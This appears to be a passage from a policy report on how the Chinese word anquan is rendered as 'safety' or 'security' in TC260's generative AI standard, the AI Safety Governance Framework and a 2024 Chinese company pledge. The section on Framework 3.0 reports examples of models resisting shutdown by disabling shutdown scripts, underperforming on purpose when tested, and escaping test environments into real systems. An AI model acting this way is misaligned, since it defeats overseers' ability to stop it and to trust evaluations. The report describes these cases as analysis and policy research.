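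The English wording also changes between versions, much as it did between TC260's 2019 white paper and the draft AI law. The English versions of TC260-003 and the 2025 standard both call for a "safety management strategy" when a company updates its model, and the Chinese clauses are identical. CSET's translation of the May 2024 draft, which came between them, uses "security management strategy" for what is almost certainly the same Chinese phrase.

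### The clause on deception and weapons

One passage in TC260-003 looks much more like AI safety as English-speaking researchers use the term. It asks companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also asks them to focus on the risk that people use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

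The passage appears in only one of the four versions, TC260-003 of February 2024. It was not in the October 2023 draft, it was gone by the May 2024 draft, and the 2025 national standard has no equivalent. Citing "the Chinese generative AI standard" as evidence that China regulates deceptive or self-replicating AI is therefore accurate only if the citation refers to TC260-003.

The provision was weak even before it was removed, because TC260 placed it among the general provisions in chapter 4, and the assessment that companies had to carry out covered only chapters 5 to 8. No company had to show that it had done anything about deception or self-replication. The later versions don't explain the removal. The drafters may have removed the provision because each baseline requirement in the standard came with a check, and nobody could test for these risks with keywords and sample questions. This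 is a guess, and the removal alone doesn't show that the drafters had stopped worrying about them.

In this passage, CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), uses "security risks" for malware and weapons. This is consistent with the footnote, because the harm is deliberate. But the Chinese term is 安全风险, which CSET translates as "safety risks" in the title of Appendix A. This is one of the few places where the translation departs from "safety risks", so a search for that phrase would miss the sentence that AI safety researchers would most want to find.

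### The anquan assessment

The standard, TC260-003, matters more because it supplied the method for an assessment required by the government's Interim Measures for generative AI. The CAC and six other bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August that year. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo an anquan assessment (安全评估) and file their algorithms with the regulator. The quoted wording is from China Law Translate's version, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

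A company could do the assessment itself or hire somebody else to do it. It marked every provision in the four chapters as met, not met or not applicable, attached its evidence and submitted the report with its filing. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all had to sign. According to the Guangzhou city government's filing guide, the provincial internet regulator passes applications for large models up to the CAC, which publishes the filing numbers of successful applications. The 2025 standard omits the paperwork, but its introduction describes supporting the filing system as one of its purposes.

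Under Article 17, a service needs an assessment if it can influence opinion or get people to act together. This criterion is political, and it does not cover whether the service could injure someone or attract hackers. The CAC's 2017 rules on new technology in online news already defined an anquan assessment in terms of a technology's effect on public opinion, its capacity for social mobilisation and the resulting content risks. In November 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued similar provisions for internet information services. Sabio (2025) presents these in English in *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*.

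Most English versions use "security assessment". China Law Translate uses it for Article 17, and SESEC uses it when describing TC260-003 as the benchmark for that assessment. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, also uses the term and explains that the assessment helps ensure "user security", which most English speakers would call user safety. CSET uses "safety assessment" in its translations of the standard, but in 2026 it referred readers to China Law Translate for the measures. Readers who follow that reference have to work out that the two terms refer to the same assessment.

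Both terms are also misleading. The Chinese procedure mostly checks content and data. It includes little of the penetration testing that "security assessment" suggests and, since the clause on deception and weapons was removed, almost none of the testing for dangerous capabilities that "safety assessment" often means in AI.

The measures are also the source of the 31 risks. Article 4 has five items: core values, discrimination, commercial conduct, the rights of others, and transparency and accuracy. The five groups in Appendix A follow them in the same order and often in the same words. But in the Chinese text of Article 4, anquan occurs only once, in "national security". TC260 took a list of legal duties, including respect for copyright and business ethics, and called breaches of them "anquan risks". Some of the confusion in English therefore began in the Chinese. Unfair competition, for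 example, isn't an obvious anquan problem, so no translation of anquan can make it sound like an obvious safety or security problem.

The English word used in an article may reveal little about the rules that follow from it. Article 13 of the measures requires services that are "safe, stable, and sustained", in China Law Translate's version. The matching heading in TC260-003, on stability and continuity, contains rules about hackers, with clauses on malicious input and vulnerable code. Another article of the measures, which has "security" in English, led largely to rules about content.

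### What CSET put at the top

CSET opens each translation with a short headnote, which many readers will see before the footnote on anquan. The headnotes have varied much more than the footnote has.

In November 2023 and again in April 2024, CSET noted that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, were familiar internationally, while others were specific to the "tightly censored Chinese internet". As an example of the latter, it gave guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

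CSET's December 2024 headnote to the draft national standard was blunter. It described the draft as primarily a means of keeping AI from producing material that the Communist Party objects to. The examples it gave were mostly things like pornography, hate speech, bullying, libel and breaches of copyright, along with criticism of the Party's hold on power. The headnote is right about the importance of content, but it overstates the Party's role, since most of the examples have little to do with protecting one-party rule.

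The headnote is also hard to reconcile with the footnote a few pages later. According to the headnote, the draft is primarily about content that the Party objects to, but according to the footnote, it is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The two descriptions are consistent only if criticism of the Party counts as an accident whenever a chatbot produces it unprompted. But TC260 had foreseen that problem, since it listed subversion first among the 31 risks.

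By May 2026, the political content was gone from CSET's headnote. CSET described the final standard as an effort to improve "the safety and security of generative AI services" and highlighted the standard's added detail on personal information and copyrighted works. It also doubted how far China could enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies competed so fiercely.

The standard was no less political than the draft. It kept the same list of core-values risks. It lacked two content rules from TC260-003, a requirement that companies guide models towards "positive" content and a ban on officially blocked information in training data, but so did the May 2024 draft, for which CSET wrote its most political headnote. CSET's general view doesn't seem to have changed much either. In an overview of its translations, CSET (2025) wrote that China's generative AI standards, taken together, reflect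 the leadership's concern about output the Party finds objectionable. CSET's headnote to a companion draft from the same period, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, explicitly mentioned censorship.

The most likely explanation is that the 2026 headnote mainly covers what was new. Readers who knew the earlier translations would have missed nothing. A newcomer would find "safety" in the title, personal data and copyright in the headnote, and accidents in the footnote, but would not reach the list that begins with subversion until page 17.

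### What readers of each title would miss

Someone who knows only the authors' title would expect a document about hackers, not rules on discrimination, minors and medical advice. Readers of CSET's title would expect those rules, but not the backdoor checks and code audits. CSET's title may also attract people looking for rules on catastrophic risk, which the national standard doesn't contain. Readers wouldn't expect political control from either title.

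If CSET had to choose between "safety" and "security", "safety" was the better choice for this text. Both titles lack the word "content". The law firm Taylor Wessing used it in *Navigating the complexities of AI content safety* (2024), which told clients that the requirements would call for sophisticated content moderation and data management.

Other lawyers also looked at what the standard covers, not just its title. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* kept "security", but it compared the prohibitions in Appendix A with China's general rules on online content and found that they largely matched. Anyone advising a company on compliance would eventually have to read the appendix, which makes it clear that the standard covers content.

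The risk is greater for people who rely on summaries and databases. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) summarises the May 2024 draft as an effort to stop AI from producing "detrimental content", a phrase that does not suggest politics. AGORA also warns that its copies of translations may omit footnotes and translators' notes. Readers of its copy of TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, may therefore see CSET's "safety" without CSET's explanation of it.

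The closest thing to a documented misreading comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation around the world. *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) classifies the standard as "cybersecurity regulation", and two other entries in the database list it under copyright and data protection. The standard covers all three subjects, so each label is defensible, and the database may hold further entries. But someone relying only on these labels to find Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say would miss the standard. This misreading is possible, but the entries are not evidence that anyone has made it.

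## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 used "security" in the English title of its generative AI service standard, and CSET changed the word to "safety". In September 2024 TC260 published 人工智能安全治理框架 under the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework", but several lawyers and news services, including China's state news agency, then used "security" instead.

The Framework lists the risks of AI and gives developers, service providers, users and officials non-binding advice on how to deal with them. TC260 has released a version every September during China's Cybersecurity Week: 1.0 in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Each came with a complete English text, whereas TC260 gave the service standard only an English title. The Framework is therefore the best place to see how the committee itself translates anquan.

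### The official English, phrase by phrase

The English in the table below comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Most of the Chinese comes from *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which repeats the same phrases. The Chinese for "ideological security" comes from the China Media Project's article on version 1.0. For the heading "Safety and security risks", the table uses the term in the headings of 3.0.

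| Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
| 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观 | a vision of common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal emphasis on development and security |
| 包容审慎、确保安全 | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety |
| 安全、可靠、公平、透明 | safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent |
| 安全风险 | Safety and security risks |
| 意识形态安全 | ideological security |
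| 供应链安全 | supply chain security |

Anquan (安全) is in every row. The official English has "safety" or "safe" three times, "security" four times and both words once.

TC260 generally writes "safety" where anquan directly follows "AI", as in "AI safety risks". It writes "security" in existing English compounds, such as "national security" and "data security", and in most passages about attackers. CSET used much the same case-by-case method for the draft AI law, and TC260 doesn't explain its choices either.

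TC260 took the two phrases about a "vision" and "equal emphasis" from a diplomatic document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 and which version 1.0 is meant to implement. In the Initiative they describe how states should behave towards one another, so "security" is the natural translation, but the Framework uses them to introduce a list of principles for AI. In the Chinese text of 3.0, a single sentence moves from the vision of anquan to the balance of development and anquan, and then to the anquan risks of AI. In the English text of 1.0, the word changes from "security" to "safety" partway through this sequence, as it does in Article 78 of the draft law.

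An English reader may therefore take "equal emphasis on development and security" to be about economic growth and national defence. The Chinese phrase can just as well mean that developing AI and keeping it safe matter equally, a familiar position in the English-language debate about AI.

Elsewhere the official English is inconsistent. Section 2.1 of version 1.0 is headed "Safety and security risks", but chapter 3, which classifies these risks, calls them "AI safety risks". Both words appear again in chapter 5, where TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), as archived by AGORA, calls for "safety and security risk governance mechanisms". Models need a "security protection mechanism" in chapter 4, while large systems need "safety protection capacity" in chapter 5. The Chinese is probably 安全防护 in both places.

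The heading "Inducing traditional economic and social security risks" in version 1.0 is misleading because it could be read as referring to pensions. It refers to the use of AI in finance, energy, traffic and medicine, where a hallucination (an invented answer that a model presents as fact) or a wrong decision could hurt people. TC260 describes the result as "security threats to users' personal safety", although the causes it lists include ordinary malfunctions as well as attacks.

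By 2026 the committee had become more consistent, at least in its headings. The English table of contents of 3.0 uses "safety" for anquan every time, and "security" appears only in the committee's name.

"Safety" would be the wrong translation in the phrase "supply chain security". TC260 describes the risk as certain countries using export restrictions and technology barriers to cut off chips, software and tools, and the 3.0 text includes the same description. Yet an interview with a law professor in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) uses "supply chain safety", which would suggest defective parts to most English readers.

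### Twenty-six risks

Version 1.0 lists 26 risks, 13 inherent in the technology and 13 that come from its use. The table sorts a sample of them into attacks, accidents and political control, a division TC260 did not make.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples that trick a model | attacks |
| Backdoors in development tools | attacks |
| Help with making biological or chemical weapons | attacks |
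| Hallucination | accidents |
| AI that seizes control from humans | accidents |
| Content that threatens "ideological security" | political control |
| "Cognitive warfare" | attacks and political control |

Eight of the Framework's 26 risks mainly involve people with hostile aims, or nine if an export ban counts as an attack. In the generative AI service standard, none of the 31 listed risks is an attack on a model. If TC260 had chosen its English titles by how many risks involve attackers, the Framework would have been the one called "security". The committee used "security" in February 2024, "safety" in September 2024 and "security" again in April 2025, so the titles don't reflect a change of mind about what anquan means.

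Political control takes up little space in the list, but TC260 states it openly in the English text. Under the heading "Risks of information and content safety", TC260 writes that AI-generated content threatens "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". The white paper on national security divides the two words in the same way, with "safety" for people and "security" for the state and its politics. The item covers false information, bias, privacy leaks and infringement, whether or not an attacker causes them, though an engineer could misread the change from "safety" to "security" as a change from accidents to attacks.

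"Cognitive warfare" is harder to classify. The item covers fake news, extremist propaganda and social media bots that gain the power to set the public agenda. These are attacks, since someone is acting with hostile intent, but their targets include a country's "social systems". This wording again closely follows the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems (社会制度) and social order. In official Chinese usage, China's own social system is socialism under the Party. Diplomats wrote the phrase as a rule about how states should treat each other, but in a document for Chinese companies and officials it also describes something for them to defend.

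### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 added

Version 2.0 kept the basic structure and added detail, including a method for grading risks by how capable an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out three subjects that received more coverage: open-source models, jobs and other social effects, and catastrophic risks. The catastrophic risks include terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons and AI escaping human control. Version 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

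Loss of control was already in version 1.0 of the Framework, as the last of its 26 risks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces how the passage changed. In 2024 TC260 wrote that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control.

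Version 3.0 keeps that principle (可信应用、防范失控) and applies it to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. TC260 names agents going out of control as a prominent risk and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. Version 3.0 also lists threats to human survival and development among the dangers that require prompt action, along with threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding sentence in version 1.0 mentioned only the last three.

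The phrase "loss of control" also needs careful reading, because it can refer to more than a rogue machine. The official English text of 2.0, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, includes a risk of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning the spread of weapons knowledge to terrorists. In version 1.0, the phrase could also cover a self-driving car that stops responding properly after an attack. A search of the English texts for the phrase would return all of these uses together.

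The clearest additions in 3.0 are two boxes of examples. Box 1, which TC260 bases on industry reports, covers unexpected autonomous behaviour by models.

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish their task.
- Some recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better assessment.
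- Some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

TC260 does not name the models. The last example resembles a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. The Straits Times also mentions that incident.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and its test results harder to trust. English-speaking researchers would call all of this AI safety, and some of the vocabulary around the box probably also comes from their work. TC260 refers to insufficient 安全对齐, usually translated as "safety alignment", and to 安全护栏, "safety guardrails". A translator is returning these terms to their English originals, so has no real choice to make.

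Box 2 is about AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself, a case where the English distinction between "safety" and "security" is hard to apply. TC260 has in mind an agent with a legitimate task that oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and breaks into another system. This is an accident because no human intended any harm, but the owner of the other system has still suffered an attack and would call a security team. The translator's choice of word depends on whose point of view they take. Chinese uses anquan for both, and TC260 put the item under risks to cybersecurity (网络安全).

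The preface to 3.0 first raises AI-assisted cyberattacks, then dangers that spread from networks to the physical world, and finally the possibility that AI improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the whole paragraph. The concern about cyberattacks was topical, since the state security minister had warned of attacks with American models the day before the release.

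### Who changed "safety" to "security"

Chinese state media changed "safety" to "security" almost at once. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) appeared a day after version 1.0. Xinhua seems to have translated from the Chinese without looking at the official English, because its wording of the principles also differs. For example, TC260's "inclusive and prudent" became "accommodative and prudent". A day later, Qiu's China Daily report, *Governance framework promotes AI security* (2024), used "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" where TC260 has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent".

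Lawyers were divided over whether to translate *anquan* in the framework's title as "safety" or "security". DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) kept the official word, "safety", and so did Ma, of the Chinese firm AnJie Broad. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, an article for the American firm Haynes Boone, chose "security" and put the Chinese title beside it. The article quotes the opening sentence of the official English version word for word, so Mark must have known of that version. The firm may have thought "security" the more natural translation, or the more natural word for a cybersecurity committee to use.

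The regulatory news service MLex used "AI safety" in both *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) and *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). *China* (2024), from its competitor DataGuidance, has "AI safety governance framework" in the headline but "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in the first sentence, and later mentions "AI safety risks". A reader could reasonably think that TC260 had issued two frameworks on the same day.

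By version 2.0, China Daily had adopted the official title. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) used it to report the release, and the newspaper used it again for version 3.0. However, the text of a November 2025 article on the same Framework still referred to "AI security risks" (China Daily, 2025).

Other publications also kept "security" in the title. GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025) reads like a literal, possibly automatic, translation of the Chinese announcement. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, from a civil society project, still contains a line attributing the summary to ChatGPT. Neither page proves that translation software prefers "security" for anquan. But anyone who runs a Chinese announcement through such software without opening the attached English text is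 likely to end up with a title that TC260 didn't use.

None of these articles draws a false conclusion from the wrong title. Mark correctly presents the Framework as non-binding guidance for developers, providers and users, and DataGuidance's summary covers the contents fairly. But someone who searches for the official title may miss the articles that use "security", and someone who searches for "security" may miss those that use "safety". Even with "Safety" in the title, the Framework can be poorly classified. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* has the right title for version 2.0 but files it, like the service standard, under "cybersecurity regulation".

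A few writers avoided the choice by leaving anquan out. The China Media Project translates 内生安全风险, which TC260 translates as "inherent safety risks", as "endemic generative AI risks". This loses little, since a risk is already a danger, and it is often the simplest solution where anquan comes directly before "risk". Anquan can't be left out of the framework's title, because an "AI Governance Framework" could cover any aspect of AI governance.

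### What readers concluded

The more serious disagreements are about emphasis, and they arose mainly between people who knew the text well.

The China Media Project's article on version 1.0 deals mostly with practical problems such as crime, leaked secrets, misinformation and discrimination. It treats the scenario of AI seizing control as a "final flourish" at the end of a long list that experts anywhere would recognise. It also says that hallucinations and poisoned training data could compromise "ideological security". The project's researchers had earlier found it easy to make Chinese chatbots produce politically harmful content, and one chatbot, from the company iFLYTEK, hallucinated when asked about the Tiananmen massacre. The article describes the Framework as a roadmap, or even a wishlist, with the details still to come.

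*AI Safety in China #17*, from Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, found a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models, in the same document. The text supports both readings, but the China Media Project's better reflects the proportions. Of the 26 items in Version 1.0, one is on uncontrollable AI and one is on weapons. Two items in an official document are still newsworthy for Concordia AI's readers, who want to know whether China takes such risks seriously at all.

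Sheehan and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, give the most balanced account of version 2.0. They begin with the Party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content. They argue that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect this to change. But they also see the new material on open-source models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers.

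Their ranking is based on what China has made compulsory. A reader could not have worked it out from the Framework alone, because version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them. Whichever English word appears in its title, the Framework is therefore limited evidence of China's priorities, because a risk can stay on the list for years without leading to a rule.

Sheehan and Singer also observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control. In this report's terms, loss of control is an accident, but for the Chinese leadership it is also a political danger. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 is meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang treats these as one bottom line, although English speakers usually assign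 them to different fields.

ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 podcast discussion, cites version 2.0 of the framework as a sign that AI safety has risen on the government's agenda. The speaker adds that Beijing has not yet decided its position on the subject. This assessment seems about right, given that the framework is non-binding.

Version 3.0 reached a wider public, partly because it came out during an international argument about slowing AI down. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, uses it to show that Beijing also worries about AI that accelerates its own progress, and argues that American and Chinese companies and researchers should share safety information directly. In the column's English, the framework warns that AI "may show" this trend, but according to TC260's Chinese preface, AI has already shown it (已显现出).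 A reader who relied on "safety" was not misled about this passage, and if anything got a weaker version of it. But because the column is about rogue AI, its readers would have little reason to expect the framework to give so much space to stolen credentials, poisoned data and blocked chip exports.

### Who the English is for

If TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreigners, "safety" might be a diplomatic choice, and the passages on catastrophic risk might be meant to impress other governments. If it wrote mainly for Chinese companies and officials, those passages are better evidence of what the authorities think. Sheehan and Singer discuss the question for version 2.0, and the evidence supports both readings.

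The English text is itself evidence of a foreign audience, since few Chinese officials or engineers would need it. In version 3.0 it runs to 82 pages, against 48 for the Chinese. Version 1.0 describes itself as a way to build consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. In its announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC points to the attention the first version received abroad and hopes for cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. Lin (2025), an article in the English edition of a Chinese science newspaper, puts global collaboration before risk management in its headline, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*.

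Other evidence, however, fits Sheehan and Singer's conclusion that the Framework's main audience is domestic, and that abroad China wants to lead by example. TC260 has released every version at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. In 2025 the UN General Assembly met a week later, and China used it to present a different AI initiative. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the Framework, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice in Chinese, lists a CAC technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that drafted it, along with companies and research institutes.

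A document for Chinese officials can still have an English title chosen for foreigners. By 2024 "AI safety" had become the usual term in international diplomacy, and Britain had an AI Safety Institute. If TC260 wanted other governments to recognise its document, it had good reason to use the same term. This would also explain why the service standard, which concerns companies that operate in China, kept "security". This is a guess, because TC260 has given no reason for either title. The committee kept "safety" after Britain's institute dropped the word from its name.

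If the translators did have foreign readers in mind, they may have adjusted the tone in a few places. TC260's official English for version 1.0 is slightly milder than the Chinese about social order. It has AI "transforming" traditional ideas about employment, reproduction and education, where the China Media Project's translation has AI "subvert" them. The official English is slightly stronger about loss of control. It says "there is a risk" of such a future, while the China Media Project and Reuters both translate the Chinese as saying that it cannot be ruled out.

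Two phrases are weak evidence that TC260 deliberately cleaned up the English for foreign readers, and the translation has other signs of haste. The English table of contents of 3.0 misspells "management" and translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next. TC260 also kept "ideological security" (page 9) and "cognitive warfare" in the official English version of 1.0, which is stronger evidence against a deliberate cleanup.

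## The December 2024 company pledge and the argument over what it promised

In December 2024, three months after TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework, seventeen Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge, 人工智能安全承诺. Its organisers issued it in Chinese and English. The English title is "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments", but the English text often uses "safety and security" for anquan.

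Two specialists drew nearly opposite conclusions from the pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw Chinese developers agreeing with Western ones on the need for safeguards around the most powerful models. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thought they had made a different promise, which put political security first.

### Who organised it and who signed

CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the 2018 white paper, drafted the pledge and released it through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium whose secretariat is CAICT. The first signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, Ant, 360, ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. By January 2026 the pledge had 22 signatories.

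Some of the signatories' names are hard to recognise in AGORA's copy of the English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Searching the page for "DeepSeek", the signatory that foreign readers cared about most, therefore returns no results.

### Six promises in two languages

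The companies made six promises.

1. Risk management: to name a leader responsible for AI anquan, assess risks, set "safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models.
2. Testing: to have red teams (testers who try to make a system fail) examine models before each release or update, and to test how reliably large models work in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
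3. Data: to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and protect business secrets and private information.
4. Infrastructure: to run penetration tests, report vulnerabilities and prepare for incidents.
5. Transparency: to publish their governance measures and explain what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
6. Research: to study risks in new applications such as agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to publish the findings.

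The promises on data and infrastructure are mainly about attacks, while those on testing and research are mainly about accidents. None of the six promises mentions political content.

In July 2025 CAICT published an expanded version, 中国人工智能安全承诺框架, with Chinese and English side by side. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted it. The Chinese text in the table comes from the expanded version, which keeps most of the 2024 English wording.

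| Commitment | Chinese | English, 2024 | English, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 安全团队 | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 1 | 安全风险管理机制 | safety and security risk management mechanisms | security and safety risk management mechanisms |
| 1 | 安全风险基线 | safety risk baselines | security and safety risk baselines |
| 2 | 模型安全测试 | safety and security testing | security and safety testing |
| 3 | 数据安全 | data security | data security |
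| 4 | 基础设施安全 | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |
| 5 | 安全治理 | safety and security governance | safety and security governance |
| 6 | 前沿安全研究 | frontier safety and security research | frontier safety and security research |

The 2024 English version uses "safety and security" six times, each time for a single anquan, with no obvious rule for when to use both words. In the first commitment, companies set up "safety teams" to run "safety and security" mechanisms, so an English reader could wonder who is responsible for security. The sixth commitment uses "security risks" for bias, discrimination and uncontrollable systems, which most English speakers would call safety risks.

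In 2025 the translators reversed the order to "security and safety" in the title and through the second commitment, but they went back to "safety and security" from the fifth commitment onwards. CAICT gave no reason for the change.

Two other differences may affect how a foreigner reads the text. The Chinese preamble says that promises of self-discipline are key to winning 社会信任, the trust of society. In the English, this becomes the trust of "the global community" in 2024 and of "the international community" in 2025. Whoever wrote the English clearly had foreign readers in mind. The English preamble also describes the companies using "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development", which sounds like a remark about engineering. The Chinese (以高水平安全保障高质量发展) is a stock phrase in Party writing on national security, where anquan has its widest meaning. The companies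 may have included it only as a courtesy, but it is the closest the pledge comes to politics, and the political meaning is lost in the English.

### Singer's case for convergence

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers had signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others.

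Singer found "strong similarity" between the two documents. In both, companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and an internal organisation to manage risk. Both also call for more research into the risks of large models and for using AI to address global problems. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul document had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. That would fit a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before joining the international one. Singer's example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China released shortly before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

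Singer also noted that the Chinese companies promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models, while the Seoul signatories promised to set red lines, meaning levels of risk they would not accept, and to say what they would do if a model reached one. He suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive in China at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

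This difference matters more than Singer allowed, because red lines are the part of the Seoul text most directly concerned with catastrophe. A "safety risk baseline" is usually a minimum standard to meet, whereas a red line is a limit at which work has to stop. Singer also described both sets of companies as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats". The Chinese pledge follows its promise to red-team with ordinary reliability tests in classrooms, hospitals and banks, and doesn't mention severe threats. Its closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", in a list that starts with bias.

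Singer's second reason for taking the pledge seriously was that AIIA promises tend to become law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups made recommendations and produced an earlier self-discipline pledge, and both fed into China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is good evidence that the 2024 pledge may have consequences, but weaker evidence of what they will be, because a later Carnegie paper with Singer as lead author traces those same rules largely to the Party's wish to control online content.

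### Colville's answer

Colville's article for the China Media Project appeared in July 2025, shortly after China announced an action plan on global AI governance. He called Singer's piece well researched and thought dialogue on catastrophic risk worth pursuing, but he objected to the growing belief abroad that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. Besides Singer, he cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

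Colville's summary is a little stronger than what Singer wrote. He says Singer found "strong similarity" in how the two AI communities think about preventing catastrophe. But Singer used those words to compare two documents, and wrote of "catastrophic risks" when describing Seoul, not the Chinese pledge. Still, the summary isn't unfair, because Singer also claimed "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards, which is a claim about what people think.

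Colville's own argument starts from the generative AI service standard, with its 31 risks and its bank of test questions. The final standard came out after the pledge, but the signatories knew from earlier versions what it would contain. By Colville's count, 10 of the 17 helped draft it. He concluded that the signatories probably take "AI safety and security" to mean much what it means in the standard, "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first".

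He also drew on a set of sample test questions that was marketed as a supplement to the standard and written partly by a key body in the standard's drafting. Under these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. The samples are much more explicit than the standard, so they are better evidence of how a company might apply the rules than of what TC260 formally requires.

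### Checking the count

The published standard names 41 drafting organisations. The table compares the list in CSET's translation with the seventeen signatories.

| Link to the standard | Signatories |
|---|---|
| The company itself is a drafter | Baidu, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, China Mobile, 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Another company in the same group is a drafter | Alibaba, Huawei, 360, China Telecom |
| Not on the list | ByteDance, Megvii, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, SenseTime, Tencent |

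Colville's figure of ten holds up. Seven signatories of the pledge are on the list of the standard's drafters, and Alibaba, Huawei and 360 are there through sister companies. By the same rule, China Telecom would be an eleventh, since its network security company helped draft the standard and its AI company signed the pledge.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the list doesn't show who wrote which clause, and a company may join a drafting group mainly to keep the rules bearable. Colville's argument doesn't really depend on the count either. Tencent and Zhipu didn't help draft the standard, but they still have to meet it if they offer the public a chatbot.

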